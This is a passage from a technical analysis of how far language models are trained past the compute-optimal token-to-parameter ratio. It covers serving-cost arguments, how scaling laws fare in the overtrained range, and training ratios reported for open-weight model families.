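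They fitted both versions to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters, and extrapolated to training budgets of 10²⁵ FLOP. Both versions give an optimum far above 20 tokens per parameter, and the accuracy version's is higher than the loss version's. Among their own small models, at a training budget of 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best overtrained model on six of eight tasks had 37 million parameters, which works out at about 3,100 tokens per parameter (k ≈ 156) and 27 attempts. On the other two tasks, the best had about 600 and 190 tokens per parameter.

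Applying this fit to frontier models is a large extrapolation. The largest training budget in the fit is nearly 400,000 times smaller than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the tasks are simple. The measure also counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, which helps a user only when something can pick out the right attempt, such as a test suite for a program. Otherwise, the extra attempts are less useful, and the case for a smaller model is weaker. Many current models also use their serving compute on one long chain of reasoning, which these laws do not cover.

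### A hundredfold estimate for frontier models

In *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (April 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh asked Reiner Pope how overtrained frontier models are. Pope, who heads the chip startup MatX and used to work on AI chips and software at Google, guessed about a hundredfold.

Pope begins with a rule of thumb that when one cost rises as another falls, their sum is often lowest where the two are equal. He therefore sets a developer's spending on pre-training (the main run on text), reinforcement learning and serving equal. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at tasks, called rollouts, and the developer reinforces whatever led to success. N appears in all three costs and cancels out. After allowing for slow generation, Pope concludes that a model should serve about as many tokens as it was pre-trained on.

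He then estimates the traffic, starting from about 500 million tokens a second for a large provider. He assumes that one model handles a tenth of that and is replaced by a newer model after two months, which gives 260 trillion tokens. He rounds this to 200 trillion. He also guesses that a frontier model has 100 billion active parameters. The 20-to-1 rule would give such a model 2 trillion training tokens, so 200 trillion is a hundred times as many.

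Reported figures support the traffic assumptions. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reported API traffic of about 22 billion tokens a minute, and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports nearly 32 billion by October, or about 530 million a second. Gemini 4 Neon's 70 million tokens a second is somewhat above Pope's figure for a single model.

The equal-cost rule is less reliable. For the cheapest model, serving compute equals training compute only when q is 2, meaning a 1% smaller model needs 2% more data. At Llama 3 8B's position, q is 5.2, so serving should take more than four times as much compute as training. Close to the law's minimum model size, reducing serving costs further requires a disproportionate increase in training costs.

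Pope's numbers are also inconsistent with each other under the condition. If a model serves as many tokens as it trains on, the bracket is only 4/3, which raises the best ratio to 2.2 times the optimum. With 200 trillion tokens of each, the cheapest model would have about 6 trillion parameters. If the model does have 100 billion parameters and serves 200 trillion tokens, it should train on 34 trillion tokens under the condition, and k is 17. A model of that size would have to serve about 2,750 trillion tokens to justify training on 200 trillion, and serving that many would take 21 months at Pope's rate.

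N cancels out of the equal-cost rule, so the rule doesn't determine how large the model should be. The factor of 100 depends on the guess of 100 billion active parameters, which is separate from the economics. It also depends on Pope's choice to count active parameters. If the model had DeepSeek-V3's proportions, its total would be about 1.8 trillion parameters, giving 110 training tokens per total parameter and a k of 5.5.

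### Whether decoding, rollouts or latency close the gap

The 2.2 is based on FLOP, but Pope was counting costs. Decoding (generating output) uses chips less efficiently than training does. Pope puts its efficiency at about 30%, so w is 3.3. With equal numbers of training and served tokens, this raises the best multiple from 2.2 to about 8. Reaching 100 this way would require a w of about 12.5, almost exactly what Sardana and colleagues' assumptions imply.

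However, their assumption of 1% utilisation looks too pessimistic for a large provider. They took it from a 2022 paper by Pope and colleagues as the low end of what serving achieves, and they attribute such low figures to small batches. A batch is the group of requests that a server processes together, reading the model's parameters from memory once for all of them. Pope told Dwarkesh that a model like DeepSeek-V3 needs a batch of two to three thousand sequences to use the chips well, and that a system running such a batch produces about 128,000 tokens a second. Traffic of 50 million tokens a second could keep nearly 400 of these systems full.

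Prices also suggest a moderate figure. Pope recalled that output tokens typically cost three to five times as much as input tokens, which he takes as a sign that memory speed limits decoding. If w were 5 for every token, the multiple would be about 16. Prompt tokens cost less than that, so the average should be lower.

Reinforcement learning narrows the gap further. A smaller model uses less compute for every rollout, so rollouts belong in the bracket alongside served tokens. Each rollout token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, or up to 6 if the developer also trains on it. If pre-training, reinforcement learning and serving each take a third of the spending, the bracket is 3 and the best multiple is about 22. Pope sets serving equal to the other two combined in his final equation, which makes pre-training a quarter of the total. The best multiple is then about 49, within a factor of about two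 of his answer.

Whether developers spend that much on reinforcement learning is uncertain, and Pope said he had no inside information on the split. When OpenAI's o3 was a current example, the industry research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that laboratories generally spent little on it compared with pre-training, though they wanted to spend more. There is also reason to expect reinforcement learning to need a lot of generation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that a model may have to write thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded, whereas pre-training provides something to learn from at every token. The calculation assumes that a smaller model needs no more rollouts than a larger one, and the saving shrinks if it needs more.

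Latency, the time users wait, could push developers towards small models at any level of traffic, because customers pay more for speed. According to the podcast, some coding services charge six times as much for output that arrives 2.5 times as fast. If a developer caps model size to keep responses quick, all further training compute has to go into more data, and only the supply of text limits k.

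But size is only one influence on speed. In *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025) found that the latency of models of the same size can differ by a factor of 3.5, mainly because a network has to run its layers in order. One model with about a billion parameters was slower than another with 14 billion. These measurements were made on a single chip handling one request at a time, so they may not carry over to a busy data centre. Still, a developer who wants speed can build a wider network with fewer layers, without cutting parameters.

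### What holds overtraining back

All of this assumes that the developer has as much training text as the optimum calls for, an assumption that Sardana and colleagues state. Pope's model would need 200 trillion tokens, 13 times what Meta used for Llama 3. Dwarkesh had heard 150 trillion for a frontier model but called the figure poorly sourced. With the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek reports for V4-Pro, a model with 100 billion active parameters would have a k of 16.5, however many people used it. The constraint is tighter for larger models, since doubling the active parameters while keeping the same data halves k.

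Developers also have to choose a model's size before they know how much people will use it. Bian and colleagues argue that this makes the approach impractical, and that developers really start from the memory of the device that will run the model and from the data they have. Pope points out that a laboratory may also train a model, find that it falls short of the frontier, and throw it away. If there is an even chance of that, expected serving is half that of a successful model. In a plan that splits costs equally between training and serving, the best multiple then falls from 7 to about 3.

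A developer can be quite wrong about demand without wasting much compute. In the Chinchilla example, with 10 trillion tokens served, lifetime compute is lowest for a model with 35 billion parameters and a k of about 5. A 50B model with a k of 2 and a 25B model with a k of 16 would reach the same loss, and either would use less than 15% more compute over its lifetime. Even an outsider who knew the traffic exactly would therefore be left with an eightfold range of k that makes reasonable economic sense.

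A short lifetime, like low demand, reduces the reason to overtrain a model. At 50 million tokens a second, a model that lasts two months serves 260 trillion tokens, and one that lasts a year serves nearly 1,600 trillion. But the relevant lifetime may be longer than that of a single release if a developer builds several releases on one pre-trained model.

New chips that make training and serving cheaper by the same percentage leave the condition unchanged. Only improvements specific to serving favour larger models, and there have been some. Dwarkesh contrasts Nvidia's older eight-chip servers, which have about 640 gigabytes of fast memory, with its newer 72-chip racks, which have 10 to 20 terabytes. He suggests that developers had to wait for such racks before they could serve models with several trillion parameters. Pope agrees that the larger racks help a great deal, chiefly because their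 chips can read a big model's parameters in parallel, which speeds up its answers. For a model that serves as many tokens as it trained on, a fall in w from 12.5 to 3.3 would lower the best multiple from about 100 to about 8.

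## What training runs far past the optimum show

All the capability-based estimates so far use a scaling law fitted to models trained on at most 341 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B was trained on 1,875, and closed models built for heavy use may have been trained on as many. Several research groups have trained small models well past 341, and their results give some idea of how far to trust the law in that range.

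### Slower gains than the law predicts

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three web datasets, at ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. These runs produced the parallel lines behind their version of the law, which has a nearly constant exponent. To test how well the law extrapolates, they fitted it to five small runs, only one of them overtrained (11 million parameters, 320 tokens per parameter), and predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 640 tokens per parameter. The prediction was close, even though that run took about 300 times as much compute as the five small ones together.

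*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) refitted the Chinchilla formula to the lower-compute runs in several published collections and predicted the loss of the tenth that used the most compute. The typical error was 3.7% of the loss on the runs from Gadre and colleagues and 2.3% on the original Chinchilla runs. That is accurate enough for a developer planning a training run, but not for an outsider inferring a model's size or training compute from its loss, because 1% of Llama 3 8B's loss is a tenth of its reducible loss.

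| Llama 3 8B's true loss | Size estimate | Compute estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% lower than the law predicts | 5.7× too high | 3.1× too low |
| As the law predicts | 4.2× too high | 5.5× too low |
| 1% higher than the law predicts | 3.2× too high | 9.3× too low |

So the direction of the law's error for overtrained models matters. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. Only the 150M model was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling in every case, though each further improvement took far more data.

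Small models keep improving when trained far past the compute optimum, and some researchers take this as evidence against de Vries's idea that a model can be too small to match a compute-optimal one. That conclusion seems too strong, because the Chinchilla law also predicts continued improvement. A small model would refute the idea only if its loss fell below the floor that the law sets for its size.

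Their refitted coefficients are more informative. When they fitted the law only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated the benefit of training for much longer. With their published coefficients, that version predicts that going from 20 to 10,000 tokens per parameter lowers the 150M model's loss by about 0.84. The version fitted to all the runs predicts about 0.57. Both numbers are rough, because the coefficients are rounded and no version fitted the 150M model's longest runs well. If the corrected Chinchilla law has the same flaw, Llama 3 8B belongs in the bottom row of the table, and the size errors calculated earlier would be too large and the compute errors too small.

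Roberts and colleagues got a similar result. They fitted two laws, one predicting loss on a task and the other predicting accuracy, to 85 models from an existing compute-optimal study. They then tested the laws on 21 overtrained models of their own, the most heavily trained of which used at least 3,100 tokens per parameter. Both laws predicted better performance than the overtrained models achieved, with an average error of 2.8% for loss and 8.4% for accuracy.

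The irreducible loss, E, is supposed to be a property of the text, but Sardana and colleagues estimated it at 0.17 when they used only runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter and at 1.45 when they used all their runs. Such a large change suggests that the narrower set of runs did not contain enough information to determine the coefficients. In that case, a law fitted to those runs could extrapolate badly even if its form were right.

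### Why a law needs a wide range of ratios

Kricheli and colleagues explain how this happens. When α and β are equal, runs at a single ratio of tokens to parameters determine only the sum of the two penalties. Unequal exponents could in principle make it possible to separate them, because the ratio between the penalties then changes with model size, as N^(β−α). But in the corrected law, the exponents differ by just 0.018. The largest model in the experiments by Kricheli and colleagues is 15 times the size of the smallest, so the ratio between the penalties changes by only 5% from one to the other.

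This doesn't matter as long as the next model has the same ratio. But suppose a study at 20 tokens per parameter measures the reducible loss perfectly, and we want to predict the loss of a model of the same size trained at 1,875. By the corrected law's exponent, the data penalty falls by a factor of 5.3. The reducible loss then falls by 40% if half of it was data penalty, 16% if a fifth was, and 65% if four fifths was. The original runs are consistent with all three. We could work out the split if we knew that 20 was the optimal ratio, since the two penalties are about equal at the optimum, but we can't find the optimum from runs at a single ratio.

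Kricheli and colleagues quantify the problem with the condition number, which measures how much a fit magnifies small errors in the data. They prove that, for runs at one ratio, the condition number for A and B grows as 1/(α − β)². With Hoffmann and colleagues' rounded exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, this factor is 278. With the corrected exponents it is about 3,100, which makes single-ratio studies look worse than the rounded exponents suggested.

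The cure is to vary the ratio while keeping the same model sizes. Going from 20 to 400 tokens per parameter cuts the data penalty to a third and leaves the size penalty alone, which makes the two easy to tell apart. Kricheli and colleagues turn this into a test that researchers can apply before training anything. Calculate r^(−β) for each ratio r in the study. The variance of these numbers should be at least

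(1 + the average of r^(−2β))² / κ

where κ is the largest acceptable condition number, which they set at 100. With β = 0.28, a study that divides its runs equally between 20 and 400 tokens per parameter passes with 22% to spare. One that uses 20 and 100 has less than half the variance it needs. Ratios in between add little, so they recommend two ratios that are far apart, each with the same number of runs and a wide spread of model sizes.

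The test is only approximate. With the model sizes Kricheli and colleagues used, the exact condition number for 20 and 100 is an acceptable 80. A twentyfold range is therefore a safe target, while a fivefold range is doubtful.

The lowest ratio matters as much as the range. A heavily overtrained model has little data penalty left to measure, so a study made up entirely of such models fails however widely their ratios vary. By the formula, this happens when the lowest ratio is above about 290 tokens per parameter for β = 0.28, or about 77 for the corrected β of 0.37. Even Llama 3 70B has a ratio of 214, which is above the limit for the corrected β. Anyone calibrating on recent open-weight models would therefore need to include some older or deliberately undertrained models, which differ in other ways.

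Of the 24 published scaling study designs that Kricheli and colleagues could check, 11 had the required variance and 13 did not. The Chinchilla runs had 5.6 times the required variance. A set of models trained at 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter to predict the performance of OLMo, an open model, had 47% of it.

The experiments are less decisive than the algebra. Kricheli and colleagues trained one group of models at 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and another on a grid of ten model sizes and 12 dataset sizes. Laws fitted to the narrow group matched the runs used for fitting more closely, but their average error on held-out runs was 0.237, against 0.156 for the grid. The grid did better in 97.3% of repeated fits, but these all used the same training runs, so they are little guide to how the result would vary if the models were trained again. In a repeat of the comparison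 at ratios of 10 to 15, the more varied design did better only 19 times out of 30, which could be chance. On ten public collections of runs, many with larger models, it did better half the time.

Training runs that cover a wide range of token-to-parameter ratios only determine the coefficients of the formula the researcher has chosen, so wide coverage alone doesn't show that the formula is right.

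### Laws in which size and data interact

The Chinchilla formula adds the two penalties, so extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 models and found that the benefit of extra data depends on the model's size. In their law, Farseer, both B and β vary with size. On larger test runs, including one with 25.1 billion parameters, Farseer's average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula. The gain was smaller on 117 models trained on code, for which *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports errors of 0.82% for Farseer and 1.03% for Chinchilla.

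Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, get the interaction from a single extra number, c (they write k):

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^c

With c = 1, this is the Chinchilla law. They used 404 Farseer runs and 134 of their own, which had between 134 million and 4.9 billion parameters and up to about 2,360 tokens per parameter. In each set, they held out the largest models and the longest runs for testing and fitted the law to the rest, including 302 of the Farseer runs. The best fits had c between 0.31 and 0.45. On the held-out runs with the most data for their model size, the new formula reduced the average error from 1.98% to 0.88% for the Farseer runs and from 1.44% to 0.58% for their own. On the original Chinchilla runs, c was 0.77 and the new formula was about as accurate as the Chinchilla law, so the interaction is weaker in the data behind the corrected law.

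When c is below 1, extra data helps large models more than small ones. An additive law fitted to the whole range then tends to underestimate loss for small models and overestimate it for large ones when there is a lot of data. This may explain why Li and colleagues found that the additive law overestimates loss when there is a lot of data, while Sardana and colleagues, whose longest runs used their smallest model, found that it underestimates loss.

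For an outsider, the new formula has a convenient property. Two models have the same loss whenever A/N^α + B/D^β is the same, whatever the values of c and E. The earlier method for finding the equivalent compute-optimal model therefore still works, with different coefficients. Applying it to Llama 3 8B with the coefficients that Videau and colleagues published gives:

| Runs behind the law | Formula | Optimal tokens per parameter | Size estimate | Compute estimate | Largest possible size error |
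|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (corrected law) | Additive | 19 | 4.2× too high | 5.5× too low | 6.8× |
| Farseer | Additive | 370 | 2.1× too high | 1.2× too low | 16× |
| Farseer | With interaction | 52 | 3.5× too high | 3.0× too low | 6.5× |
| Videau and colleagues | Additive | 24 | 4.3× too high | 4.1× too low | 8.8× |
| Videau and colleagues | With interaction | 54 | 2.5× too high | 5.6× too low | 2.9× |

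These numbers are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded and Llama 3 8B's 15 trillion tokens are about 30 times the most used in either set of runs. Every version makes the size estimate too high, by a factor of about 2 to 4, and the compute estimate too low, by anywhere from almost nothing to a factor of nearly 6. In both sets of runs, including the interaction lowers the limit on how much overtraining alone can inflate a size estimate.

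Much of the disagreement is about the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. Li and colleagues conclude from their own law that it rises steadily with compute, while Videau and colleagues, using the same runs, conclude that it falls. Extrapolated to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, their law gives 20 to 40 tokens per parameter and the additive law gives about 380. A frontier model trained on 400 tokens per parameter could be heavily overtrained or close to optimal, depending on which formula is right. But Videau and colleagues found that the optimal ratio rises in their own runs, so they attribute the direction of the trend to the data and the architecture.

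### The penalty depends on the recipe

The results of overtraining experiments also depend on how well the researchers tuned the long runs. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (Everett and Qiu, 2026) compared four optimizers, the algorithms that adjust the parameters at each step. Everett and Qiu trained a 51M-parameter model with k up to 256 (5,120 tokens per parameter), a 124M model with k up to 32 and a 253M model with k up to 8, and tuned the learning rate separately for every combination.

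The settings that worked best at k = 1 were often wrong for longer runs. The best weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters during training, grew roughly as the square root of k. Lowering the learning rate linearly worked better at k = 1, but a cosine schedule worked better at k = 8 and k = 32.

The ranking of the optimizers changed too. Over most of the range, AdamW, the standard optimizer, needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens as Muon to reach the same loss. A third optimizer, ADANA, started well behind Muon but gained on it as k grew. The number of tokens AdamW needed to match ADANA rose as k to the power 1.15 to 1.20, so ADANA's advantage over AdamW roughly doubled between k = 1 and k = 100.

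Some of the penalty in earlier experiments may come from poor tuning, because Gadre and colleagues chose their settings at 20 tokens per parameter and kept them for the overtrained models, and Roberts and colleagues also held theirs fixed. Tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Videau and colleagues adjusted the learning rate and batch size for each combination of model size and amount of data, and still found that small models gain less from extra data.

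To an outsider, a better optimizer looks like extra training data, but the resulting overestimate of training compute is smaller for an overtrained model. If a new optimizer made each token worth 1.5 tokens, the corrected law implies that a compute-optimal model with Llama 3 8B's loss would appear to have used almost 50% more training compute than it did. Llama 3 8B itself would appear to have used only 13% more, because most of its reducible loss comes from its limited size.

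### Harder fine-tuning and quantization

Developers care about more than pre-training loss. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that very long pre-training makes models harder to adapt afterwards, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining. They saw it in several models of different sizes and architectures. Their theory implies that the damage is worst when the fine-tuning task is unlike the pre-training data, and that it may then be unavoidable. They leave open how much the effect depends on the optimizer, the data and the training objective.

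Quantization, which stores the parameters at lower precision to make serving cheaper, could cause a similar problem. Springer and colleagues also saw the effect when they made simple changes to the parameters, and rounding is such a change. This would reduce the savings that justify overtraining. The cost calculations by Sardana and colleagues assume that the developer rounds the parameters to 8 bits before serving, with no loss of quality.

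Neither problem seems likely to stop closed developers from overtraining heavily. Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned their models on three sets of science questions, using two methods. The best number of tokens per parameter fell slightly, but with equal budgets for training and serving, the best overtrained model still beat the best compute-optimal one in all six comparisons. On one set, the overtrained model scored 56.1% against 29.0% with one method, and 66.8% against 57.6% with the other. Meta's fine-tuned Llama 3 8B also performs well for its size. A closed developer can reduce the mismatch further by including text similar to the fine-tuning tasks in the pre-training data. Developers will probably choose a somewhat lower ratio of tokens to parameters than serving costs alone would suggest.

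### The distance to frontier models

Researchers can only afford extreme ratios with very small models:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts and colleagues | 37 million | 3,100 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Everett and Qiu | 51 million | 5,120 | 8.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Videau and colleagues | 134 million | 2,360 | 2.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Sardana and colleagues | 150 million | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
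| Gadre and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 640 | 7.6 × 10²¹ |
| Sardana and colleagues | 2.5 billion | 500 | 1.9 × 10²² |
| Llama 3 8B, for comparison | 8 billion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for comparison | 49 billion active | 670 per active parameter | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 500 times as much compute as the largest of these experimental runs. The 25.1B model that Li and colleagues trained is much bigger than the others, but it was trained on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter, so it provides no evidence about overtraining at that size.

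The gap matters because model size and data interact, so results from small models don't reliably predict how large ones behave. If extra data helps large models more, a model with 50 or 100 billion active parameters could lose less from overtraining than the 150M model did at the same ratio. The experiments also used only dense models, so it remains unclear whether to use total or active parameters.

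## What open model families and developers' own reports disclose

Developers of open-weight models have used far more training tokens than is compute-optimal for models much larger than those in the experiments, and they have published the token and parameter counts. These counts are the best available guide to the ratio of training tokens to parameters that a closed developer might choose.

### Ratios from Llama 1 to late 2026

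Epoch AI has collected sizes and token counts for open-weight models up to mid-2025, and most of the later figures come from developers' own reports. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that DeepSeek designed around the cost of serving long inputs. *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. In the table below, training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

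| Model | Year | Total / active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B | 2023 | 65B (dense) | 1.4T | 22 | 22 | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70B (dense) | 2T | 29 | 29 | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 70B (dense) | 15T | 214 | 214 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405B (dense) | 15.6T | 39 | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
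| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 109B / 17B | 40T | 367 | 2,350 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 400B / 17B | 22T | 55 | 1,290 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen 72B | 2023 | 72B (dense) | 3T | 42 | 42 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2 72B | 2024 | 73B (dense) | 7T | 96 | 96 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2024 | 73B (dense) | 18T | 248 | 248 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 2025 | 235B / 22B | 36T | 153 | 1,640 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
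| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671B / 37B | 14.8T | 22 | 400 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 284B / 13B | 32T | 113 | 2,460 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6T / 49B | 33T | 21 | 670 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 552B / 16B | 45T | 82 | 2,810 | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1T / 32B | 15.5T | 16 | 484 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 2026 | 376B / 24B | 15.1T | 40 | 640 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |

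At first, the ratios rose because developers added data to models of the same size. Between November 2023 and September 2024, Alibaba increased the training data for its Qwen models with about 72 billion parameters from 3 trillion to 18 trillion tokens. Meta did much the same between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. Both companies then switched to mixture-of-experts models, which sharply reduced the number of active parameters.

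Size is a poor guide to training compute after that switch. Llama 4 Scout has about a quarter of Maverick's total parameters and the same number of active ones, but Meta used nearly twice as much compute to train it. Both took less compute than Llama 3 70B. DeepSeek's latest models show that capability is a poor guide too. DeepSeek reports that the V4.1-Flash base model is about as good as V4-Pro's at knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a third of the total parameters. By the formula, it also took less than half the training compute. DeepSeek attributes this to the architecture and better training data.

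The newest Qwen model in the table is from 2025, but *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) tests the knowledge of a newer one, a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion total and 17 billion active parameters. If Alibaba trained it on at least as much data as Qwen3, it used more than 2,100 training tokens per active parameter and more than 90 per total parameter.

The token counts are not perfectly comparable, because developers split text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion training tokens for a model whose tokenizer can merge several words into one token. The same text would make more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers its developers tested. Meta also changed its tokenizer between Llama 2 and Llama 3, which raised the average English token from 3.17 to 3.94 characters, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Tokens per parameter rose 7.5-fold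 between the two 70B models, so the amount of text per parameter rose more than ninefold.

Other differences are harder to correct, but they are small compared with the hundredfold variation in the ratio. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 45 trillion tokens include images, and the table leaves out the 196 billion parameters in its lookup memory. The model activates only 8 billion parameters while reading a prompt and 16 billion while generating text. The table uses the 16 billion because training requires a prediction at every token. The K2-Horizon flagship went through another 1.9 trillion tokens of "mid-training" after the main run, and counting them would raise its ratio by an eighth.

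### What the 3.1× trend rests on

Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman found in August 2025 that, overall, training tokens per active parameter had grown 3.1× a year since 2022, as listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Recent models were trained on about 400 tokens per active parameter, about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

The underlying table from Epoch AI has 37 models, 33 of them with a ratio, running from Chinchilla in March 2022 to EXAONE 4.0 in July 2025. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the 33 ratios reproduces the published 3.1×. The same table makes it possible to check how much of the growth comes from the move to mixture-of-experts models:

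| Models included | Growth per year, active parameters | Growth per year, total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All 33 | 3.1× | 2.3× |
| Dense models only (27) | 3.4× | 3.4× |
| All except BLOOM and GLM-130B (31) | 2.4× | 1.8× |

The move to mixture-of-experts models explains only a minor part of the trend up to mid-2025. Tokens per total parameter grew more slowly than tokens per active parameter, but still more than doubled each year. The ratio also grew faster among dense models alone than across the whole set, partly because one of the earliest models in the table, a 2022 translation system, was a mixture-of-experts model that already had 97 tokens per active parameter.

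The growth rate depends about as much on the starting point as on the choice of parameter count. BLOOM and GLM-130B, both from 2022, had only two or three tokens per parameter, consistent with the advice that Chinchilla overturned. Leaving them out lowers the growth rate from 3.1× to 2.4×, so some of the growth is recovery from undertraining, which is unrelated to cheap serving.

A few of the token counts are also estimates. Epoch AI marks its figure of 6.2 trillion tokens for xAI's Grok-1 as speculative, and it lists 29 trillion for Mistral Large 2, although Mistral published no figure. Both models are close to the line, so removing them would hardly change its slope.

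Since then, the switch to mixture-of-experts models has mattered far more. Between Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3 235B-A22B, training tokens per active parameter rose from 248 to about 1,640, while tokens per total parameter fell from 248 to 153. Between Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick, tokens per active parameter rose 34-fold, while tokens per total parameter rose by less than half. DeepSeek had already switched before V3, and its flagship's ratio of tokens to total parameters has barely moved, from 22 to 21.

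Extending Epoch AI's trend line to November 2026 gives about 2,000 training tokens per active parameter, but models from around then vary widely. The K2-Horizon flagship used 640 tokens per active parameter. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with 80 billion total parameters and about 3 billion active ones. Its developers used 17.5 trillion tokens in the main training stage alone, or about 5,800 per active parameter. Some flagships no longer follow the trend. Zhipu's GLM-4.5, from July 2025, has a ratio of about 720, and GLM-5, from February 2026, has a ratio of about 710.

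The supply of good text may be one reason. *Kimi K2* (2025) cites the limited amount of high-quality data as a reason to get more learning out of each token. K2-Horizon's developers generated about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pre-training. The shortage gets worse as flagships grow. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens to make K2.5, bringing the total to roughly 950 tokens per active parameter. Its successor, K3, has 2.8 trillion total parameters (Kimi, 2026), of which 104 billion are active, according to the Kimi model card. Keeping K2.5's ratio would have taken about 99 trillion tokens. If K3 were trained on the same amount of data as K2.5, it would have fewer than 300 tokens per active parameter.

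### Whether active or total parameters measure overtraining

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 670 tokens per active parameter, which suggests extreme overtraining, but only 21 per total parameter, which suggests none. The K2-Horizon family provides unusually direct evidence on which ratio to use. Its developers trained a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a sparse model with 36 billion total and about 4.7 billion active parameters on the same 22 trillion tokens. The sparse model matched the dense one, or came within a few points of it, on every benchmark.

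The sparse model is therefore about as capable as a dense model of nearly its total size. An outsider who compared it with dense models trained on the same amount of data would estimate about 32 billion parameters, which is close to the total count and seven times the active count. They would estimate training compute at 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times the true figure of 6.2 × 10²³. Overtraining, by contrast, makes compute estimates too low, so the two errors can partly cancel for a closed model that is both sparse and overtrained. Both errors make the estimate of its active size too high.

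Sparsity may not explain the whole difference, because the sparse model also has a new kind of attention layer and a new gate, both of which the developers introduced to improve its reasoning. It is also less sparse than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, activating about an eighth of its parameters rather than about a thirty-third. However, *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* also reports that among Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with equal numbers of active parameters, the mixture-of-experts models scored higher than the dense ones.

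### The spread within a family

The ratio of training tokens to parameters varies widely within the Llama 3 family. Meta trained the 8B and 405B models on nearly the same amount of data, so the 8B model's ratio is 49 times that of the 405B model.

| Family | Highest tokens per active parameter | Lowest tokens per active parameter | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, dense models | 60,000 (0.6B) | 1,125 (32B) | 53× |
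| Llama 3 and 3.1 | 1,875 (8B) | 39 (405B) | 49× |
| K2-Horizon | 5,800 (3.7B) | 640 (375B-A23B) | 9× |
| Gemma 3 | 2,000 (1B) | 519 (27B) | 4× |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2,460 (Flash) | 670 (Pro) | 4× |

The spread in tokens per parameter within a model family depends on how the developer allocates data. Alibaba trained every Qwen3 model on all 36 trillion tokens, so the ratio is inversely proportional to model size. Google gave larger Gemma 3 models more data, from 2 trillion tokens for the 1B model to 14 trillion for the 27B, which kept the ratios much closer together. The K2-Horizon developers combined the two approaches. Four of their models share one 22-trillion-token dataset, but the smallest, meant for phones, got only 5 trillion tokens and the flagship got 15.1 trillion.

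Sparsity can also raise a model's ratio of training tokens to active parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about as many total parameters as Qwen3-32B, the largest dense Qwen3 model, but *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) puts its active parameters at 3.3 billion and its training data at about 36 trillion tokens. That is nearly 11,000 tokens per active parameter, about ten times the ratio for Qwen3-32B.

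Very small models extend the range further, but their token counts can be misleading. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 1B at 9 trillion tokens, or 9,000 per parameter. Meta made that model by cutting down the 8B model and then training the result to imitate larger Llama models, so the 9 trillion tokens and the compute calculated from them leave out the training that went into those larger models.

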